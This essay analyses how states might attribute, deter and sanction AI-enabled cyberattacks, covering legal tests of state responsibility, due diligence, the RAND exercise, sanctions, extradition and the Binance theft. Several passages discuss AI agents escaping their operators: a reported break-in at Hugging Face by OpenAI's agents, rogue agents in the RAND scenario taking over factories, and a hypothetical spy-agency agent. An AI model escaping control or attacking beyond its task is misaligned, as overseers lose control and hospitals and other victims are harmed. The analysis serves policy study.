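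Scher and colleagues argue that the Council should be small because AI moves quickly and the two powers would insist on control anyway. The Council's members would also pay the regular budget. Older agreements have shared power more widely without losing the strongest states. The IAEA's board reserves 13 of its 35 seats for countries with advanced nuclear technology, and the other 22 are filled by election. Rich and poor countries have equal numbers of seats on the committee that runs the ozone fund. An AI coalition that wanted the votes of the Group of 77 could share seats in a similar way and offer poorer members computing power they could use.

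### When one supplier breaks ranks

A penalty is much less effective if one large supplier ignores it. China and Russia have sustained North Korea's economy through years of UN sanctions. Russia protected Syria in the Security Council after Syria used chemical weapons. It has also blocked updates to the control lists of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control group that decides by consensus.

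Chips are better suited to joint control than most goods. Belfield points out that many steps in making advanced AI chips depend on one to three companies, while each of the sensitive nuclear goods he compares them with has 6 to 59 manufacturers. But China is building its own chip industry. And Taiwan, which makes most advanced AI chips, cannot easily sign a treaty because few governments recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could declare itself bound by the treaty, as it has with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

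Model weights are much harder to control than chips. A supplier that breaks a chip embargo has to keep shipping, and customs officers may catch any shipment, but a company only has to publish a model's weights once.

### Whether fear can replace penalties

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that an agreement on superintelligence would hardly need enforcing. They think a race to build it could start a war between great powers, end in loss of control, or give a few people in the winning country overwhelming power. A government that understood this would want to race only if it thought its rival was racing, a situation game theorists call a trust dilemma.

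In the paper's example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0, on the reading that fits the paper's argument. If a state believes with probability p that its rival will hold back, holding back is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p). Holding back is better whenever p is above 1/9, or about 11 per cent. Inspections would not have to be perfect to give a state that much confidence, and states would comply mainly because they feared starting a race.

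The result depends on how much a government values winning alone. If it puts that value at 12 instead of 2, racing is better whatever its rival does, so trusting the rival won't change its choice. Dodge and Hochberg say China's government thinks this way, and McBride and Thierer want the United States to stay ahead. Katzke and Futerman reply that such governments misjudge their own interests. They may be right, but an agreement has to work with what governments currently believe.

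Their argument also covers only superintelligence. They expect control of AI in general to fail, because its military and civilian uses look alike, and they suggest separate agreements on issues such as automated cyberwarfare. States have a weaker shared fear of cyberwarfare. A state that shelters hackers may worry about a worm that spreads beyond its makers' control, since NotPetya, which Western governments attribute to Russian military intelligence, also hit the Russian oil company Rosneft. That worry might persuade its officials to keep AI agents under closer control, but it gives them no reason to stop hackers from robbing a foreign bank when the attack harms only its intended target.

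## Establishing who is attacking and what the host state owes

When hackers rob a bank from abroad, the bank's engineers may learn within hours that the commands came from a server in another country. The bank's home government still has to find out which machines and people ran the attack, whether a state directed them and, if none did, whether the host state failed to stop them. Each finding needs different evidence, and a government can be sure of one while knowing almost nothing about the others.

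Officials use the word "attribution" for several parts of this work. *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (Chen, Coco and colleagues, 2025) separates technical attribution, which traces an operation's origin and methods, from legal attribution, which determines whether the conduct counts as a state's own. When a government publicly blames another state, the paper calls this political attribution and points out that it does not by itself give the accuser a legal basis for countermeasures.

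### The evidence and how AI weakens it

CCDCOE's *Attribution*, part of a legal reference site from a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia, collects governments' accounts of how they identify attackers. French investigators look at the servers the attackers used, their methods, the timing of their activity and the effects they wanted. German officials also use human sources, consider motives and ask whether someone else could plausibly have done it.

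Attackers can hide their location by working through hijacked machines. The last visible step may be a television box in the victim's own country, and investigators then need help from its owner or a foreign police force to find the step before. Tools taken from others can also point to the wrong country. WannaCry used an American exploit, and in 2019 British and American agencies reported that a Russian group had taken over an Iranian group's tools and servers to spy on others.

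AI agents remove some of the clues investigators use to recognise a group, such as the code it reuses, the hours it works and the language mistakes it makes. An agent can write new code for each machine and work all night. If attackers everywhere download the same open-weight model, finding that model on a captured machine does little to identify who put it there.

But agents also leave a new kind of evidence, because somebody has to give them written instructions and many of them keep notes. The message board that OpenAI's agents used before the Hugging Face break-in recorded what they were looking for. Captured instructions to attack particular hospitals would reveal more about an operator's intentions than most malware does.

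Evidence that a state ordered an attack usually has to come from inside that state, through intercepted messages, payment records or defectors. Evidence that a state failed to stop an attack is easier to get, because much of it is in the victim's own files, which record the letters it sent, the replies it received and how many days the attacking server kept running.

### The Robot Insurgency exercise

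The American research organisation RAND has simulated a crisis in which leaders must respond before they know who attacked them. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour runs of one scenario, called Robot Insurgency, each with different participants. They played senior members of the US National Security Council who had to advise the president. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts.

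In the first turn, a cyberattack had disrupted vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure across the United States, and 26 people had died in Los Angeles. Other countries reported similar attacks, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, a week later, participants learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack, had spread around the world and were taking over factories.

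Participants wanted very different responses depending on whom they blamed for the attack. They considered an attack by China an act of war and wanted to forestall a Chinese move in places such as the Taiwan Strait. For an attack by terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China, and for one by an uncontrolled AI, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for that help.

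Participants also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. In all four runs, they saw cooperation with China as vital against an uncontrolled AI and wanted a private channel to Beijing set up beforehand. They doubted that the government could analyse an unfamiliar model quickly, since most people with the skills to do so work for AI companies.

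An exercise like this can reveal that a plan depends on information its users may not have, but not how likely such an attack is or what real leaders would do with lives at stake. Smith and colleagues drew their findings from notes on the discussions, made small changes to the scenario between runs and did not count how many participants favoured each response. Everyone played an American, so nobody had to react to the accusation as a Chinese official.

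Participants in the scenario also learned for certain who was attacking after a week, which is less time than OpenAI took to notice that its own agents had escaped. The discussion centred on China, terrorists and the AI itself, but a government facing a sanctuary also has to consider that the host state may have neither ordered the attack nor tried to stop it.

### When an attack counts as a state's own

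The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the tests in its 2001 Articles on State Responsibility. The articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments accept most of them as customary law.

A state is responsible for the actions of its organs, such as its armed forces and intelligence agencies, even when they exceed their orders. Chen and colleagues give the example of a military officer who uses official systems to disable another country's power grid without permission. If the officer hacked purely to enrich himself, the state would not be responsible for the theft. A private team that depends completely on the state can also count as an organ. A company's conduct can count as the state's when the law gives the company government powers and it is using them.

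Attacks by hackers outside the government are harder to attribute to the state. Under Article 8, their conduct counts as the state's if they act on its instructions or under its direction or control. The legal scholar Kubo Mačák reads these as three separate tests, so proof that the state gave instructions would be enough, without proof that officials supervised the work.

Courts disagree about how much control over a group makes a state responsible for its actions. In 1986 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, required "effective control" of the operations that caused the harm. It found that the United States had financed, trained and armed the Contra rebels in Nicaragua but was not responsible for their abuses. Brazil, the Netherlands and Norway apply this test to cyber operations. The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a looser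 test, "overall control", which covers a state that supports an organised group and helps plan or coordinate its operations. If officials paid a ransomware gang and helped plan its campaigns but let it choose its victims, their state might be responsible under the looser test but not under the ICJ's.

A state can also become responsible for an attack afterwards by adopting it as its own. The Iranian students who seized the US embassy in Tehran in 1979 were not acting for the state, but the ICJ held Iran responsible once its leaders had endorsed the occupation and decided to continue it. Ireland suggests that support, approval or acquiescence might show that a state has adopted a cyberattack. The Commission's commentary is stricter and distinguishes adoption from mere endorsement, so a president who praises "patriotic hackers" on television has probably not adopted their attack on the state's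 behalf.

*Error 404 Responsibility Not Found* (Opinio Juris, 2022) calls it onerous for victims to prove that a state instructed, directed or controlled the attackers. A host state that hides its orders well may escape responsibility for the attack, which is why its duty to stop attackers is important.

### The Corfu Channel case

The best-known wording of that duty comes from the ICJ's judgment in *The Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (1949). On 22 October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters near the Greek island of Corfu, and 45 sailors died. Britain took Albania to court, and the judges considered whether Albania had laid the mines, arranged for Yugoslavia to lay them, or at least known about them.

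Britain had no evidence that Albania, which had no navy, laid the mines itself. To prove the arrangement with Yugoslavia, it relied mainly on a naval officer who said he had seen mines being loaded onto two Yugoslav ships. The judges held that such a serious charge required more certainty, and they never established who laid the mines.

The court found that Albania knew about the mines. Albania had watched the strait closely and had fired at passing ships. The nearest mine was only 500 metres from the shore, and the minelayers must have spent at least two hours in view of Albanian lookout posts. To test whether lookouts would have noticed them, the court's experts sent a blacked-out boat past one of the posts on a moonless night, and observers there saw and heard it. After learning of the minefield, Albania complained about British ships but not about the mines, and it opened no investigation.

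A lookout had reported the British ships almost two hours before the first explosion, but nobody warned the crews. The court held Albania responsible for this failure and said that a state must not knowingly let anyone use its territory to violate the rights of other states.

The court also held that control over territory neither proves that a state knew what happened there nor shifts the burden of proof, a limit that governments still quote. However, a victim often cannot collect evidence inside another country, so it may rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, as long as the conclusion leaves no reasonable doubt.

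This reasoning would work best against a state that watches its networks as closely as Albania watched its coast. North Korea allows very few people onto the global internet, so it could hardly claim it hadn't noticed a long attack from its own IP addresses. A small state that hosts many foreign-owned servers has no comparable way to monitor what they do.

Gathering evidence can be unlawful. Three weeks after the explosions, the British navy swept the strait against Albania's wishes, partly because it feared that somebody would remove the mines. According to the court's summary, *Corfu Channel Case (Merits)*, the judges ruled unanimously that the sweep violated Albania's sovereignty. They still used the mines it had uncovered as evidence. A government that broke into a host state's servers to identify an attacker could face the same complaint.

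### What the host state has to do

Lawyers call this duty due diligence. CCDCOE's *Scenario 07* divides a breach into six conditions, all of which the victim has to establish:

- somebody's acts violate the victim state's rights;
- the acts come from or pass through the host state's territory, or systems it controls;
- the acts would be unlawful if the host state did them itself;
- they have serious consequences for the victim state;
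- the host state knows about them or should know;
- the host state could act but does not take all feasible measures.

These conditions make it hard to hold a state responsible for tools that others misuse. In CCDCOE's scenario, one state's hacking tools leak and another state's military uses them in a ransomware campaign. The first state probably breaches no duty, because the leak is a remote cause of the harm and no general rule forbids states from passing on such tools. A state whose companies publish open-weight models could raise a similar defence.

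A host state's **knowledge** of an attack is easiest to prove if someone has notified that state in writing. According to UNIDIR's *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), a UN expert group agreed in 2021 that a state has the necessary knowledge if it is aware of an attack or if somebody has notified it in good faith. Governments disagree about whether a state must actually have known when nobody notified it. Norway would also hold a state responsible if it should have known, which Norway considers more likely when the attackers use familiar rather than new malware. On that view, a host state would have a better excuse for not knowing about an AI-driven worm that changes its methods on every machine. New Zealand, which doubts that a binding duty exists, would require actual knowledge.

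**Feasible measures** depend on what the state can do. It must make a proper effort, but it does not breach the duty if the effort fails, and it does not have to monitor all its networks. Canada would not expect a state with limited technology to detect every attack, but would expect it to respond once it knows of one. Austria says a state needs at least a basic capacity to deal with cyber incidents and must at a minimum inform the victim. So even a government that cannot shut down a server can usually reply to the victim, pass on what it knows and accept help.

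Governments disagree on whether due diligence is legally binding in cyberspace. According to CCDCOE's *Due diligence*, those that treat it as law include France, Germany, Japan and Australia, and the African Union took the same position in 2024. Britain and Israel consider it a voluntary norm, and Canada is still studying the question. The United States has not found enough state practice to support a general legal duty, but it says that a state must take reasonable steps once it is notified of harmful activity. Both camps therefore expect much the same conduct from a state that has been notified, but they disagree on whether ignoring the notice is unlawful, which affects how the victim may respond.

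In *‘Cyber Due Diligence’*, Coco and de Souza Dias think this all-or-nothing argument is misleading, because existing law contains a patchwork of duties to protect others. Costa Rica, for example, also relies on the duty to prevent serious cross-border harm, which lawyers developed mainly for pollution. In *Interlinkages between human rights, climate action and due diligence obligations of states*, Subedi (2025) suggests that the ICJ's July 2025 opinion on climate change turned due diligence from a fairly soft principle into a powerful standard. The opinion did not settle what that standard requires of a state when a hacker's server is in its territory.

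The International Law Commission took up due diligence in 2025 and appointed Penelope Ridings to lead the work. In her lecture *Due Diligence at a Crossroads*, Ridings (2026) said that scholars have shifted toward seeing due diligence as the standard of care attached to other duties instead of a duty of its own. If the Commission adopts that view, a victim would first have to name the duty that the host state performed carelessly.

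### When an agent escapes its operator

The rules on state responsibility refer to people, groups and institutions, and an AI agent is none of these. Nuno Marques, a researcher in law and cybersecurity at Leeds Beckett University, argues that if a state agency builds or deploys an agent, the state is still responsible for the consequences it could reasonably have foreseen, whether or not anyone intended them. He points out that states already answer for officials who disobey instructions. The only exception he suggests is when an outsider manipulates the agent in a highly sophisticated or unprecedented way.

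Since the Hugging Face incident, a government would find it hard to call an escape unforeseeable. But Marques is describing where he thinks the law is going, and even if an escape was foreseeable, the victim must also show that the agent's conduct broke a rule. Conduct breaks the ban on intervening in another state's affairs only if it is coercive, and CCDCOE takes coercion to include intent, which an accident lacks. A claim that the agent violated the victim's sovereignty by disabling its computers would be stronger, although Britain does not accept that sovereignty is a separate rule that a cyberattack can break.

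OpenAI is a private company, and no US official ordered its agents to attack Hugging Face, so the intrusion does not count as an act of the United States under the attribution tests. If such an agent attacked another country, the United States would be expected to take reasonable steps to stop it once it knew of the attack.

### One attack in three versions

Suppose an AI agent encrypts the patient records of 25 hospitals in a coalition state on a Monday. By Tuesday evening, investigators have traced its commands back through hijacked television boxes in nine countries to a cluster of 16 chips in the host state's capital. The agent runs on a Chinese open-weight model and uses an exploit that leaked from an American agency. On Tuesday night, the victim government sends the host state the cluster's address. By the following Monday, the agent has encrypted the records of another 15 hospitals.

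| | Ordered attack | Ignored notice | Escaped agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | Military intelligence hired hackers and chose the hospitals | A gang rented the chips, and police left them running after reading the notice | A spy agency's agent spread beyond the ministry it was meant to watch |
| Deciding evidence | Orders to the hackers | Proof that police received the notice and could have acted | The agent's instructions and logs |
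| What the host state answers for | The whole attack | Its failure to act after the notice | The whole attack, if the escape was foreseeable and broke a rule |

If military intelligence chose the hospitals, the state is responsible under Article 8. To prove this, investigators would need the order itself or a witness to it. A record of payments would not be enough, because the money might have been for something else.

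If the police ignored the notice, that does not make the host state the attacker, and it is not responsible for the 25 hospitals that lost their records before it knew of the attack. Its breach covers at most the 15 that lost theirs later, and only those that a prompt shutdown would have saved. Britain would regard even this as a failure to follow a norm, not a breach of a legal rule of cyber due diligence.

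To outsiders, an attack by an AI agent that escaped a government's control would look much like one the government ordered, since investigators would trace both to a government server. The law may also treat both as the state's own conduct. But while officials who ordered an attack have to be made to stop it, officials who lost control of an agent already want it stopped, and they know the most about how it works. If the victim accuses them of a deliberate attack, they may hide logs that would help stop the agent.

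### Acting fast and being sure

If the number of infected machines doubled daily, a week of investigation would leave 128 times as many to clean. But a state that acts too soon may target the wrong country. CCDCOE notes that a state that takes countermeasures against the wrong country acts unlawfully, even if its mistake was reasonable.

A request to shut down a server avoids much of this dilemma because it does not accuse anyone. The Netherlands says it may make such a request to another country even if it has not established that a state was behind the attack. On the first day, the victim can send the request and take the steps that RAND's participants considered right in any case, while it keeps investigating who gave the orders.

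A state's response to a request for help is also evidence of whether it is sheltering the attackers. Suppose a state that shelters attackers ignores 90 per cent of such requests and a state that knew nothing of the attack ignores 20 per cent. If the victim initially thought the two equally likely, one ignored request would raise the probability of sheltering to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.2), or about 82 per cent. A second would raise it to about 95 per cent, if the state handled each request independently. But a state without working police may ignore as many requests as one that shelters attackers. The victim might be able to distinguish these two by offering to send technicians, because a government that only lacks skills has a reason to accept.

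Technical evidence can reveal mistakes about who is responsible for an attack. Malware that disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea contained what looked like the fingerprint of North Korean hackers. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky found that the fingerprint didn't match the rest of the code and had been forged. The United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack.

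In the hospital case, the victim should doubt its theory of the attack if the attack continued unchanged after the suspected server went offline, or if the agent began encrypting the host state's own hospitals. Neither would prove the host state innocent, since an agent can copy itself elsewhere and the state's officials can lose control of an attack they ordered. The victim's officials could write down such signs before they accuse anyone, when they have less reason to explain them away.

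Outsiders can find mistakes in the evidence for an accusation only if they can see it. Many governments say international law does not require them to publish that evidence, and publishing it can expose spies. Germany agrees that there is no legal duty, but thinks a government should give information and reasons, and try to clarify the matter with the accused state where it can. If a government released technical data but withheld the names of human sources, other investigators could test at least part of the case.

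### Whether to presume that a state knew

Some lawyers would make the host state's responsibility easier to prove. One proposal that CCDCOE mentions would treat due diligence as a test of attribution, so that a careless state could be responsible for the attack itself and not only for failing to stop it. In *Statement on the First Report on Due Diligence in International Law*, Mario Oyarzábal (2026) told his colleagues on the International Law Commission that better technology raises the standard of what a state should know. This would not presume knowledge, but it would make ignorance a weaker defence for a state with modern monitoring tools.

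The case for easier proof is that the host state holds most of the evidence and gains by keeping quiet. Estonia argues that without a due diligence duty, victims would be defenceless against attacks from other states' territory. In his 1949 comment *Corfu Channel Case*, the American lawyer Quincy Wright thought the ICJ had already moved towards easier proof, because its generous treatment of circumstantial evidence shifted the burden of proof in practice.

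Brazil argues that the difficulty of tracing cyberattacks does not justify a lower standard for attributing them to a state. The African Union accepts that a state may be responsible if it should have known about an attack, but rejects any presumption that it knew merely because it controls the territory. It wants the state's information, skills and money to be considered in each case.

A presumption would also be easy to abuse. Anyone who wanted to discredit a government could rent a server in its territory and attack from there. Coalition members would risk blame too, because they have many of the world's data centres and hijacked devices. Governments that feared blame might start monitoring all internet traffic. Austria warns that due diligence must never become an excuse for violating human rights.

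A narrower rule would presume that the host state knew about an attack only if it had received a detailed notice, and would let the state answer by showing what it had done. This is close to what the UN experts agreed in 2021, and it would not punish a state for failing to detect an attack on its own. But AI could help victims or pranksters send thousands of notices a day, and a small state with three technicians could not check them all or safely shut down every server listed. The presumption would be fairer if it applied only to notices that included server addresses, times, supporting logs and a contact the technicians could call.

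## Sanctioning and prosecuting attackers and those who shelter them

Once a government has identified the attackers, or has shown that a host state ignored its notices, it can target their money and their ability to travel. It can do most of this through its own banks and courts, without the host state's consent. But these penalties have little effect on people who keep no money abroad and never travel there.

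### Freezing money and banning trade

Under an asset freeze, banks and companies must block someone's property, so the owner keeps it but cannot sell, move or spend it. Governments can freeze a whole state's assets and add a trade ban, which stops companies from selling the state certain goods or buying its exports. Governments impose these measures in response to something the state has done, unlike the tariffs meant to make a state join an agreement.

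Governments can also sanction individual hackers and the companies that serve them. Thubron explains in *The US just sanctioned a VPN for the first time* that American sanctions freeze any assets the targets hold in the United States or through Americans, and generally forbid Americans to do business with them. The freeze also covers any company that is at least half owned by the targets. Many foreign banks drop such customers too, because they fear losing access to the American financial system. But sanctions may have little effect on a hacker who lives in Russia and takes payment in cryptocurrency.

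In July 2026, Britain and the EU sanctioned 24 people and entities in Russian cyber networks, including three senior officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, according to The Hacker News' *U.S. Sanctions First VPN Service and Malware Cryptor Seller Over Ransomware Support* (2026). They also targeted the people behind Lumma Stealer, a password-stealing program that Russia had used for spying. GRU officers are unlikely to keep their savings where the sanctions could freeze them, so the main effects on them are a travel ban and a public accusation.

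A case from February 2026 shows how much depends on where a suspect lives. Operation Zero, a company in St Petersburg that buys and resells exploits, had acquired at least eight stolen hacking tools that an American company made for the US government and its allies. The thief, an Australian former employee of the American company, pleaded guilty in a US court. The United States could not arrest the Russian buyer, so it sanctioned him, his company and five associates, according to HSToday's *Treasury Imposes Cyber Related Sanctions on Russian and UAE Individuals, Entities*. An affiliated company in the United Arab Emirates probably had more to lose than the buyer, because it operated in a financial centre whose banks depend on dollars.

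### Indictments and extradition

Prosecutors can indict (formally charge) a suspect while he is still abroad, then ask another country to extradite him. A court there usually checks that the conduct is a crime in both countries and that their extradition treaty covers it, and a minister often makes the final decision. Appeals can take years.

In 2018 the United States charged a North Korean government hacker over the WannaCry attack, and in 2021 it charged two more, but none of the three has stood trial. It has had more success with North Koreans who live abroad. In 2021 Malaysia extradited a North Korean businessman to the United States to face money-laundering charges, and North Korea responded by cutting diplomatic relations with Malaysia.

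Russia's constitution forbids extraditing Russian citizens, so American investigators wait for Russian suspects to travel. They caught the hacker Roman Seleznev on holiday in the Maldives in 2014, and an American court later sentenced him to 27 years in prison. He went home in a prisoner exchange in August 2024. A government that shelters hackers can sometimes get them back if it holds foreign prisoners to trade.

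### What the cybercrime treaties require

Two treaties are meant to make this cooperation faster. The Budapest Convention, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2001, requires its parties to criminalize hacking, damage to computer systems and computer fraud. They must be able to order companies to preserve data before anyone deletes it, and must run a 24-hour contact point for urgent foreign requests. About 80 states are parties, including the United States, Japan and most of Europe, but not China or North Korea. Russia never signed, even when it belonged to the Council of Europe. It objected mainly to an article that lets investigators obtain data stored in another party's territory without asking that party's government, if someone with the right to disclose the data agrees.

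The UN Convention against Cybercrime has similar rules and is open to every state. Russia first proposed it, and 72 states signed when it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *72 states sign first global UN Convention against Cybercrime* (2025). Diario Libre's *Convención de las Naciones Unidas contra el Ciberdelito* (2026) counted 95 signatures in early November 2026, but only three ratifications. Vietnam was the third to ratify, in April, according to Việt Nam News' *Việt Nam deposits instrument of ratification for UN Convention against Cybercrime*. The convention binds no one yet, because it takes effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification.

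Some opponents think the UN convention would help governments that jail their critics. *Countries are hiding censorship in ‘cybercrime’ bills*, from the American free-speech group FIRE, points out that parties would share evidence about any crime that carries a sentence of at least four years, which in some countries includes political speech. China and Iran have signed. The convention lets a state refuse a request it believes is meant to punish someone for their political opinions, but officials would have to recognise such a request, and they might handle it in secret. The United States has not signed and says it is still reviewing the text.

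Neither treaty can force a government to hand over a suspect it is protecting. Both let a state refuse to extradite its own citizens. A state that refuses on that ground must pass the case to its own prosecutors if the requesting country asks, but they may decide that the evidence is too weak, and foreign police cannot make the arrest for them. A state may also withhold evidence if it thinks that sharing it would harm its sovereignty or security. If the state ordered the attack, its prosecutors would have to charge their own government's employees.

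The treaties are more useful in the small state that rents out data centres. Its police may be willing to help but slow, and an order to preserve a server's records could save the evidence while the formal request goes through.

### North Korea after the UN panel

North Korea has little left to lose from new sanctions, because by the end of 2017 the UN Security Council had banned most of its exports. The Council also capped the country's oil imports and told other states to send North Korean workers home by December 2019.

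From 2009, a panel of up to eight experts investigated breaches of the UN sanctions on North Korea for the Security Council. In early 2024 it was investigating 58 suspected North Korean cyberattacks on cryptocurrency companies, worth about $3 billion. Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate that March, and the panel closed at the end of April. The sanctions stayed in force because lifting them would take a new resolution, which the United States, Britain or France could veto. But the Council no longer had independent investigators to check whether states obeyed them.

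In October 2024, eleven states, including the United States, South Korea and Japan, set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) to continue the work. It has no UN mandate. MSMT's *The DPRK’s Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026) draws on information from member states and public sources, and acknowledges that the team could not verify every media report it used. Before publication, the team offered 35 countries a chance to respond.

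The team estimates that between 35,600 and 101,280 North Koreans work abroad, nearly all of them in China and Russia, and that they earned between $450 million and $800 million in 2025. The ranges are wide because outsiders can observe little directly. Tulsa Today's *North Korea Slave Labor Trade* (2026) includes a joint statement in which the eleven governments say that Russia disguises some of the workers as students. Hou's *North Korea denounces MSMT as ‘ghost group’ over its overseas labor findings* (2026) reports that North Korea dismissed the team as a US-backed "ghost group".

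Some states have acted on the team's findings. *Nations take action on North Korean IT workers after UN report* (Greig, 2026) describes how, after an earlier report on these workers, Argentina froze assets and investigated a woman accused of laundering their earnings, and Pakistan opened a case against an alleged forger. Vietnam and Laos also took steps. None of these four countries hosts many North Korean workers. China and Russia do, and they can block any new UN penalty.

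### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI attributes the theft to TraderTraitor, the North Korean group it also blames for the Bybit theft, according to Associated Press' *FBI says US has seized $1.2 billion worth of cryptocurrency* (2026). The amount is close to the total for all known North Korean cryptocurrency thefts up to December 2025, which was at least $6.75 billion according to Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, as reported in The Straits Times' *North Korea stole $2.57b of crypto in 2025, report says*.

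North Korea denied involvement in the Binance hack. President Trump, who has said he wants to restore diplomacy with Kim Jong Un, told reporters "We don't know if it's North Korea", according to Associated Press' *North Korea Denies Involvement in Binance Hack and Criticizes FBI Probe* (2026). A president who wants talks has a reason to avoid new sanctions, even when his own investigators have named the culprit.

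It is less clear how much AI the hackers used. The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) reports that they posed as company executives, drew a Binance employee into a fake recruitment process and infected his work computer. They then used that computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over two engineers' devices. Specialists interviewed for The National's *Binance hack shows AI could make crypto attacks 'more dangerous', analysts warn* (2026) had seen no sign of AI, but they spoke the day after the theft, before Binance published its account. Nick Carlsen of TRM Labs, another tracing company, believes the group is using AI heavily in its recent hacks, according to The Straits Times' *North Korea’s hackers supercharge crypto heists with AI skills*.

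According to Infobae's *Ocho grupos de hackers de Corea del Norte usan IA para atacar* (2026), Microsoft reported on the day of the theft that eight North Korean groups were using AI, with people still directing their operations. The report came out too early to establish what happened at Binance, but it lists Jade Sleet among the three groups that use AI throughout their work. South Korea's Institute for National Security Strategy notes that American and Japanese investigators treat Jade Sleet and TraderTraitor as the same group. AI probably helped the hackers prepare, but nobody has produced evidence that an AI agent ran the theft by itself.

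### Freezing and recovering stolen cryptocurrency

Most cryptocurrency transfers appear on a public ledger, so investigators can follow stolen money even when they don't know who holds it. To stop it, they need someone with control over it. The issuer of a stablecoin, a token designed to stay worth one dollar, can usually block any address. No company can block ether, the main token of the Ethereum network, so investigators have to obtain the secret key that controls it or wait until the thieves move it through a company that will cooperate.

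After the Binance theft, the issuers Tether and Circle quickly froze nearly $1.57 billion and more than $800 million respectively, as The Korea Times' *Hackers steal $6.3 bil. from Binance in record heist* (2026) reported the next day. The FBI then published 628 addresses and asked companies to refuse payments from them, according to Help Net Security's *FBI pins $6.3 billion Binance crypto heist on North Korea* (2026). Binance counted about $2.85 billion, or 45 per cent of the loss, as frozen or intercepted.

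Getting frozen money back takes longer. The US government normally has to file a forfeiture claim, and a judge then decides who has a right to the money. By 12 November the Justice Department had court permission to seize or restrain more than $1.2 billion. Six days later, a court in Abu Dhabi granted Binance a worldwide freezing order against the unknown attackers. Binance said it needed the order because some token issuers and exchanges will not return funds without one, according to The Rio Times' *Binance Wins US$6.5B Freeze in Abu Dhabi* (2026).

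On 1 December, about $27.8 million in frozen tokens moved to an address labelled as Binance's. The Korea Daily's *Binance hack recovery* (2026) called this the first major recovery. But the tokens moved again five minutes later, and Coin Insider's *$27.82 Million in Frozen USD1 Linked to Binance Hack Moves* found no confirmation that Binance controlled the wallet that received them. Even if it did, the sum is less than 0.5 per cent of what the hackers took.

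Meanwhile, the hackers were laundering money that nobody had frozen. By 22 November, they had sent $149 million in bitcoin through services that mix many people's payments to hide their origins, according to figures from the tracing company Elliptic cited in Radar Digital's *Binance hack* (2026).

### Russia and the REvil arrests

The REvil case tested whether diplomatic pressure could make a state arrest hackers it had tolerated. In July 2021 the gang encrypted the files of up to 1,500 businesses through Kaseya, an American software company. President Biden told President Putin that he expected Russia to act and that the United States would respond if it did not. Six months later, Russia's FSB raided 25 addresses and seized cash, cryptocurrency and 20 luxury cars.

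The raids did little to stop REvil's attacks, because the gang had been offline since October, when American and allied agencies broke into its servers. The arrests came while Russia was massing troops near Ukraine and negotiating with Washington, so Russia may have made them to show Washington what cooperation it could offer. Russia invaded Ukraine the next month, and cooperation on the case soon collapsed.

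Russian courts eventually convicted eight of the suspects, mainly for payment-card fraud and not for the ransomware attacks that had prompted the American request. Four received sentences of between four and a half and six years in October 2024. The other four received five years in June 2025 but were released because the judge counted their time in custody.

Polish police arrested Yaroslav Vasinskyi, the Ukrainian who carried out the Kaseya attack, after he crossed into Poland in October 2021. Poland extradited him to the United States five months later. In 2024 an American court sentenced him to 13 years and seven months in prison and ordered him to repay $16 million. The United States also charged a Russian over other REvil attacks and seized $6.1 million linked to his ransoms, but could not arrest him in Russia.

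### Sanctions on hosting firms

Hackers who are safe from arrest still need servers. Some firms, known as bulletproof hosts, attract criminals by ignoring complaints about abuse. Sanctions can cut such a firm off from its banks and suppliers, which matters because many hosts rent part of their equipment. Network operators can also disconnect a host directly, which is faster.

In July 2026 the United States sanctioned First VPN Service, which hid its customers' locations and rented servers to ransomware gangs. Since 2014 it had advertised on criminal forums that it kept no records of its users and refused to help the police, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Malware and Infrastructure Providers Supporting Ransomware Attacks Against Americans*. Its administrator used false names to buy from companies that might otherwise have turned him away because of complaints. But police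 had already taken down 33 of the service's servers in May, so the effect of the sanctions would be hard to separate from that of the raid.

Earlier cases show more clearly what sanctions do without a raid. After the EU sanctioned the host Stark Industries in May 2025, its owners moved the business to other companies. The United States sanctioned the Russian host Aeza in July 2025, and Aeza moved some of its network addresses to Hypercore, a company registered in Britain. The United States did not sanction Hypercore until November, more than four months after it sanctioned Aeza, although a host's owners can register a new company in days.

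A host that rents out AI chips could find this harder, because chips are expensive and come from few suppliers. No published case has tested that. An attacker who needs only 16 chips could look for another host.

### Evidence for each aim

Punishment works on people the police can catch, such as Vasinskyi. TraderTraitor may have only about a dozen members, so catching a few of them would once have been a serious loss to North Korea. AI may make such people easier to replace. Marcus Hutchins, a researcher at the security company Expel, studied a North Korean group that used ChatGPT and an AI coding tool. He told Wired that AI lets less skilled workers run successful campaigns.

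Sanctions and prosecutions show little sign of deterring attackers. Finance.ua's *Хакери з КНДР викрали криптовалюту на $7,4 млрд у 2026 році*, which combines figures from Chainalysis and TRM Labs, puts North Korean cryptocurrency thefts at $1.3 billion in 2024, $2 billion in 2025 and $7.4 billion in 2026. Most of the 2025 total came from the Bybit theft, and most of the 2026 total from the Binance theft. Without those two thefts, the totals would be about $0.5 billion and $1.1 billion. The yearly figures therefore vary too much to show a small deterrent effect.

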